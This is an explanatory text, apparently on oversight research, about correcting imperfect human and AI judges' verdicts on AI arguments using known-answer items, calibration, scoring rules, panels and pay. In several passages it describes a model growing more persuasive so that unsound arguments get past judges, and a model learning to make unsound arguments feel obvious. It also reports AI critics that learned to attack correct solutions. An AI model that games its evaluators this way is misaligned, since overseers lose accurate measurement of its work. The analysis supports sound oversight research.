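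Suppose a developer slips 200 known-answer items into Ines's work, half of them sound. She accepts 90 of the sound ones and 50 of the unsound ones, so *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.5. On the rest of her work, where nobody knows the answers, she accepts 80% of the arguments. The formula for the acceptance rate, *A* = π*h* + (1 − π)*f*, then has only one unknown, and solving for it gives

$$\pi = \frac{A - f}{h - f} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.75$$

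So 75% of the arguments are sound, although she accepted 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges.

The correction assumes that *h* is greater than *f*, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two were equal, Ines would accept the same share of arguments however many were sound. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that calls every answer correct and so always has an acceptance rate of 100%.

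With 100 items of each kind and 1,000 other verdicts, the estimate also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 61% to 89%. If experts instead checked 200 of the other arguments, picked at random, and found 75% of them sound, the interval would be 69% to 81%. Known-answer items are therefore an inefficient way to estimate π if the developer uses them only once and for nothing else. They become worthwhile when the developer also uses them to learn how a judge errs, or can give the same items to many judges.

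The correction can give impossible answers when there are very few items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it on an AI judge that checked whether recommended products existed. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three known examples of recommendations that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also cannot help if the judge never objects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge found no errors in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected count was still no more than zero.

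### Why the items go out of date

Now suppose the developer trains the model further. It becomes more convincing, so Ines accepts 70% of its unsound arguments instead of 50%, but 75% of its arguments are sound, as before. Her acceptance rate rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85. If the developer still uses the old value of *f*, the correction gives

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.875$$

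The share of unsound arguments seems to have halved, from 25% to 12.5%, when the model has only become better at getting them past her. In general, if *h* and *f* have changed by Δ*h* and Δ*f* since the developer measured them, the error in the estimate is

$$\frac{\pi\,\Delta h + (1-\pi)\,\Delta f}{h - f}$$

where the bottom line uses the old values. A small change therefore does more damage when the judge was poor at telling sound from unsound arguments to begin with.

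In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts can go badly wrong when its error rates differ between models. AI judges read two models' reasoning on exam questions, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler measured a judge's error rates on answers by the first model, Qwen 2.5, and used them to correct its verdicts on the second, Gemma 3. In biology, one judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

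| Biology questions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 76.6% | 71.8% | +5 points |
| Accepted by the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% | −13 points |
| After the correction | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33 points |

The uncorrected verdicts already favoured the wrong model, and the correction made the error much larger. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judge's overall skill (*h* − *f*) did not differ significantly between them, yet the correction put Gemma nine points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. Finding no significant change in the judge is therefore not enough to justify reusing old items.

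The remedy is to make new items from each new model's output. With the new value of *f*, the correction in Ines's example gives 75% again. But the gap between *h* and *f* has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2, so the margin of error with 200 items roughly doubles, from 14 percentage points to 27. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the share of right answers in an expert-checked sample of the new model's work, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest. It gives little weight to the verdicts of a judge with little skill. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of five.

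Both remedies require someone to know which of the new model's arguments are sound. That is hardest on the subjects where developers most need the measurement. The arguments that experts can check may also be easier for Ines to judge. If she accepts unsound arguments more often when nobody can check them, even new items will make the model look better than it is. Too many unsound items can also make her stricter, as the feedback images did in Epping and colleagues' experiment. The measured rates would then no longer apply once the developer removed the items.

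### Confidence and how to pay for honest answers

A judge who says how sure she is gives the developer more information than one who only says yes or no, provided she is right more often when she is more sure. She is *calibrated* if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that 80% of the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration doesn't require skill. If 75% of the arguments are sound, a judge can be perfectly calibrated without reading any of them by saying "75% likely to be sound" every time.

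Known-answer items can reveal poor calibration. If Ines is right on only 75% of the items she is 90% sure about, the developer can treat her 90% as 75%. This adjustment goes out of date in the same way as *h* and *f*.

The way a developer pays judges can also encourage them to misstate their confidence. Suppose Ines is 70% sure that an argument is sound, and the developer pays her £1 multiplied by the probability she gave to the true verdict. She earns 58p on average if she says 70%, but 70p if she says 100%, so it pays to exaggerate. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment whose expected value is highest when the judge states her real confidence. One such rule pays £1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If her real confidence is *p* and she states *r*, her expected payment in pounds is

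$$1 - p(1-r)^2 - (1-p)r^2$$

which is highest when *r* = *p*.

| Confidence she states | Payment in proportion to confidence | Proper scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50p | 75p |
| 70% (her real confidence) | 58p | **79p** |
| 90% | 66p | 75p |
| 100% | **70p** | 70p |

A proper scoring rule gives a judge a reason to report her belief honestly, but it does not make the belief accurate. She also loses very little money by being slightly off.

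Michael and colleagues used a harsher proper scoring rule in their debates about stories. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer. She lost 0.07 points if she gave the right answer 95%, and 4.3 points if she gave the wrong answer 95%. She also lost 0.05 points each time she asked for another round, which encouraged her to stop when more argument was unlikely to help. The software showed judges what they would score if each answer were right. Judges' average scores appeared on a leaderboard but did not affect their hourly pay.

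Judges in the human consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24 points. They would have scored −1 by saying 50% and stopping at once. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 points of the loss, so most of it came from confident mistakes. Someone equally accurate who always said 74% would have averaged −0.83 before that penalty. Judges of human debates did better, averaging −0.89. The typical gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in the human consultancies. In every set-up, though, judges were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure. No group judged without the scoring rule, so we cannot tell whether it helped.

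### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Khan and colleagues also found that human judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. Their debate judges tended to be underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence in non-interactive debates, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were 94% accurate on those.

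Carro and colleagues tried the same thing with people who had read debates about technology.

| Verdicts kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| At least 75% confident | 74.0% |
| At least 85% confident (27.6% of verdicts) | 75.0% |

Confidence was clearly informative, but the strictest threshold discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts, and the accuracy of the rest was still low for a safety check. The discarded verdicts were right about 56% of the time, so they contained little information. In Khan's debates, the discarded verdicts must have been right roughly 77% of the time, so discarding them lost a good deal of information.

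A developer who trains a model only on confident verdicts also gives it no feedback on the questions that leave people unsure, which may be where it most needs correcting. Confident judges are not always accurate, either. In the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues manipulated, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. If a model learns to make its unsound arguments feel obvious, a confidence threshold could favour those arguments. The developer should therefore test the threshold on new questions with known answers before relying on it.

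### What panels can and cannot correct

A developer can combine several judges' verdicts and give the confident ones more weight, instead of discarding the uncertain ones. Khan's experiment added up the confidence of up to six judges in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If the judges had erred independently, a simple majority of five would have been right 98.6% of the time, so their errors evidently overlapped only a little. However, there were only 47 questions, and the researchers could not say whether the panels corrected mistakes by judges or by debaters.

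With votes weighted by confidence, Carro's panels were right 45.8% of the time before reading a debate and 65.3% of the time afterwards. Most of this gain came from the debates, because individual judges improved too. Individuals were right 61.3% of the time after reading, which suggests that weighted voting added about four points. Unweighted voting reached 62.5%. The researchers calculated both voting results from verdicts that people had given individually, so the panels never met.

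Discussion did not help. In a separate part of the experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. When people discussed the question with two AI models instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

Voting cancels random errors but not those that most judges share. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which involve a common misconception. Suppose also that the judges' errors are otherwise independent.

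| Size of panel | Ordinary questions | Questions with a misconception | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 16% | 83% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 0% | 80% |

If the judges were right 78% of the time on every question, a majority of five would be right 93% of the time. With the shared misconception, the majority is right only 83% of the time, and a very large panel does worse than five because it is wrong every time the misconception arises. Truth bias, acquiescence and a weakness for fluent prose are shared errors of this kind. Weighting by confidence would help only if the people who avoid the error are more confident than those who make it.

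Carro and colleagues found something similar in panels of AI judges that they had given true or false beliefs. When all the judges were copies of one model, increasing the panel from three to seven did not reliably improve its accuracy. Discussion in panels of seven raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the judges were different models, but not when they were copies. Among the copies, judges in a minority were more likely to abandon a right answer (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they were more likely to abandon a wrong answer (27.8%) than a right one (11.1%). The mixed judges also had different demographic descriptions, so the effect of using different models cannot be separated from the effect of using different descriptions. It is unknown whether the same holds for people, but these results are a reason to recruit judges who are likely to make different mistakes.

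AISI also lists the option of giving less weight to poorly calibrated judges, though nobody seems to have tested it on this problem. Items with known answers would identify these judges. This could remove careless raters, but it would not help with a misconception that well-calibrated judges share.

### How payment moves the criterion

Paying judges for each correct verdict can discourage careful reading. If 95% of the arguments are sound, a judge who accepts all of them unread will be right 95% of the time, and will earn more than a judge who reads each one but is right less often.

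A developer can avoid this by paying a judge only for verdicts on known-answer items that the judge cannot distinguish from her other work. If half of these items are unsound, accepting everything would be right only half the time, and the judge would earn the most with a criterion of zero, favoring neither acceptance nor rejection. That criterion is also best for the real work if accepting an unsound argument is 19 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If the ratio is different, the developer can adjust the share of unsound items to match.

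Another option is to reward judges for each error they find, but this also requires fining them for false alarms, meaning sound arguments that they reject. The ratio of reward to fine then replaces the ratio of costs in the earlier formula for the best criterion. The table shows how Ines would judge 950 sound arguments and 50 unsound ones if she chose the criterion that earned her the most.

| Reward for each error found | Errors found | False alarms |
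|---|---|---|
| Same as the fine | 2 | 2 |
| 5 times the fine | 17 | 44 |
| 19 times the fine | 37 | 248 |
| Any reward, with no fine | 50 | 950 |

Her skill is the same in every row. With no fine, she would reject everything and claim the reward for all 50 unsound arguments. Real judges would probably not go that far, out of conscience or for fear of losing the job, but they would have the same incentive.

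No published experiment appears to have paid people for finding errors in AI arguments and counted their false alarms. The nearest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's debate training, in which AI critics rewarded only for attacks learned to attack correct solutions too. A developer who pays human reviewers per bug should therefore include some correct programs and count how many the reviewers reject.

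### When payment improves skill

Payment can raise sensitivity only if more effort would help the judge tell sound arguments from unsound ones. A bonus might lead someone to keep testing divisors of 1,001 until she reaches 7, but it would not help her judge a proof that depends on a theorem she has never learned.

In *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. Most commonly, higher pay didn't change average performance, though it usually made results less variable. It often helped in judgment tasks where extra effort makes a difference, but they knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated a violation of rationality. They treat performance as a product of effort and "cognitive capital", roughly what a person already knows and can do, and pay can increase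 only effort during an experiment.

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) asked Americans whether 16 political headlines, half of them false, were accurate. In the first experiment, with 462 people, a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy raised the average score from 10.43 to 11.01 out of 16, or from 65% to 69%.

Most of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party. People accepted 38% of these without a bonus and 52% with one. They did not become significantly better at rejecting false headlines. The bonus therefore mainly corrected excessive scepticism, which is the opposite of a credulous judge's problem. It presumably worked because people already had some idea that the headlines were true but were reluctant to admit it, whereas a rater checking an unfamiliar proof has no such knowledge.

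Competing rewards weakened the effect of paying for accuracy. In the second experiment, with 998 people, some participants could earn money both for accuracy and for predicting which headlines their own party would like. This group did not distinguish true from false headlines significantly better than people who had no bonus. A company that pays raters for accuracy but also rewards speed, or agreement with other raters, might weaken the accuracy incentive in a similar way.

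People also accepted more true headlines from the other side without being paid for accuracy. In the fourth experiment, those who read a short text about the value of accuracy and learned that they would get feedback on their answers accepted 44% of these headlines, compared with 35% for people who got neither the text nor a bonus and 49% for those with a bonus. The improvement without pay makes it less likely that the paid participants were just guessing what fact-checkers would say. Rathje and colleagues note that earlier studies had mixed results, including one in which pay increased belief in false news. Pay also doesn't eliminate people's tendency to believe familiar statements, so it is unlikely to stop repetition from making claims more believable.

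Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, compared paying people for accuracy with giving them better evidence. They asked 662 Americans to judge 18 news items. Some earned an extra 20 cents for each right answer, and some could press a button up to nine times to learn whether an item was true.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No fact-checks | 53.6% right | 54.2% right |
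| Up to nine fact-checks | 72.1% right | 72.5% right |

The fact-checks raised accuracy by about 18 points, and the bonus made no significant difference. More surprisingly, people checked no more items with the bonus (39%) than without it (40%), although they could have checked half of them for free. A follow-up with a bonus five times as large gave similar results. People checked less often when they had already heard of an item or thought it easy to judge.

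If they had used all nine checks and scored 54% on the other nine items, they would have been right about 77% of the time. Few judges of AI arguments have a button that gives the right answer, but many can run a program or look up a reference. Requiring them to check a random sample of the arguments they feel sure about may therefore improve accuracy more than a larger bonus would.
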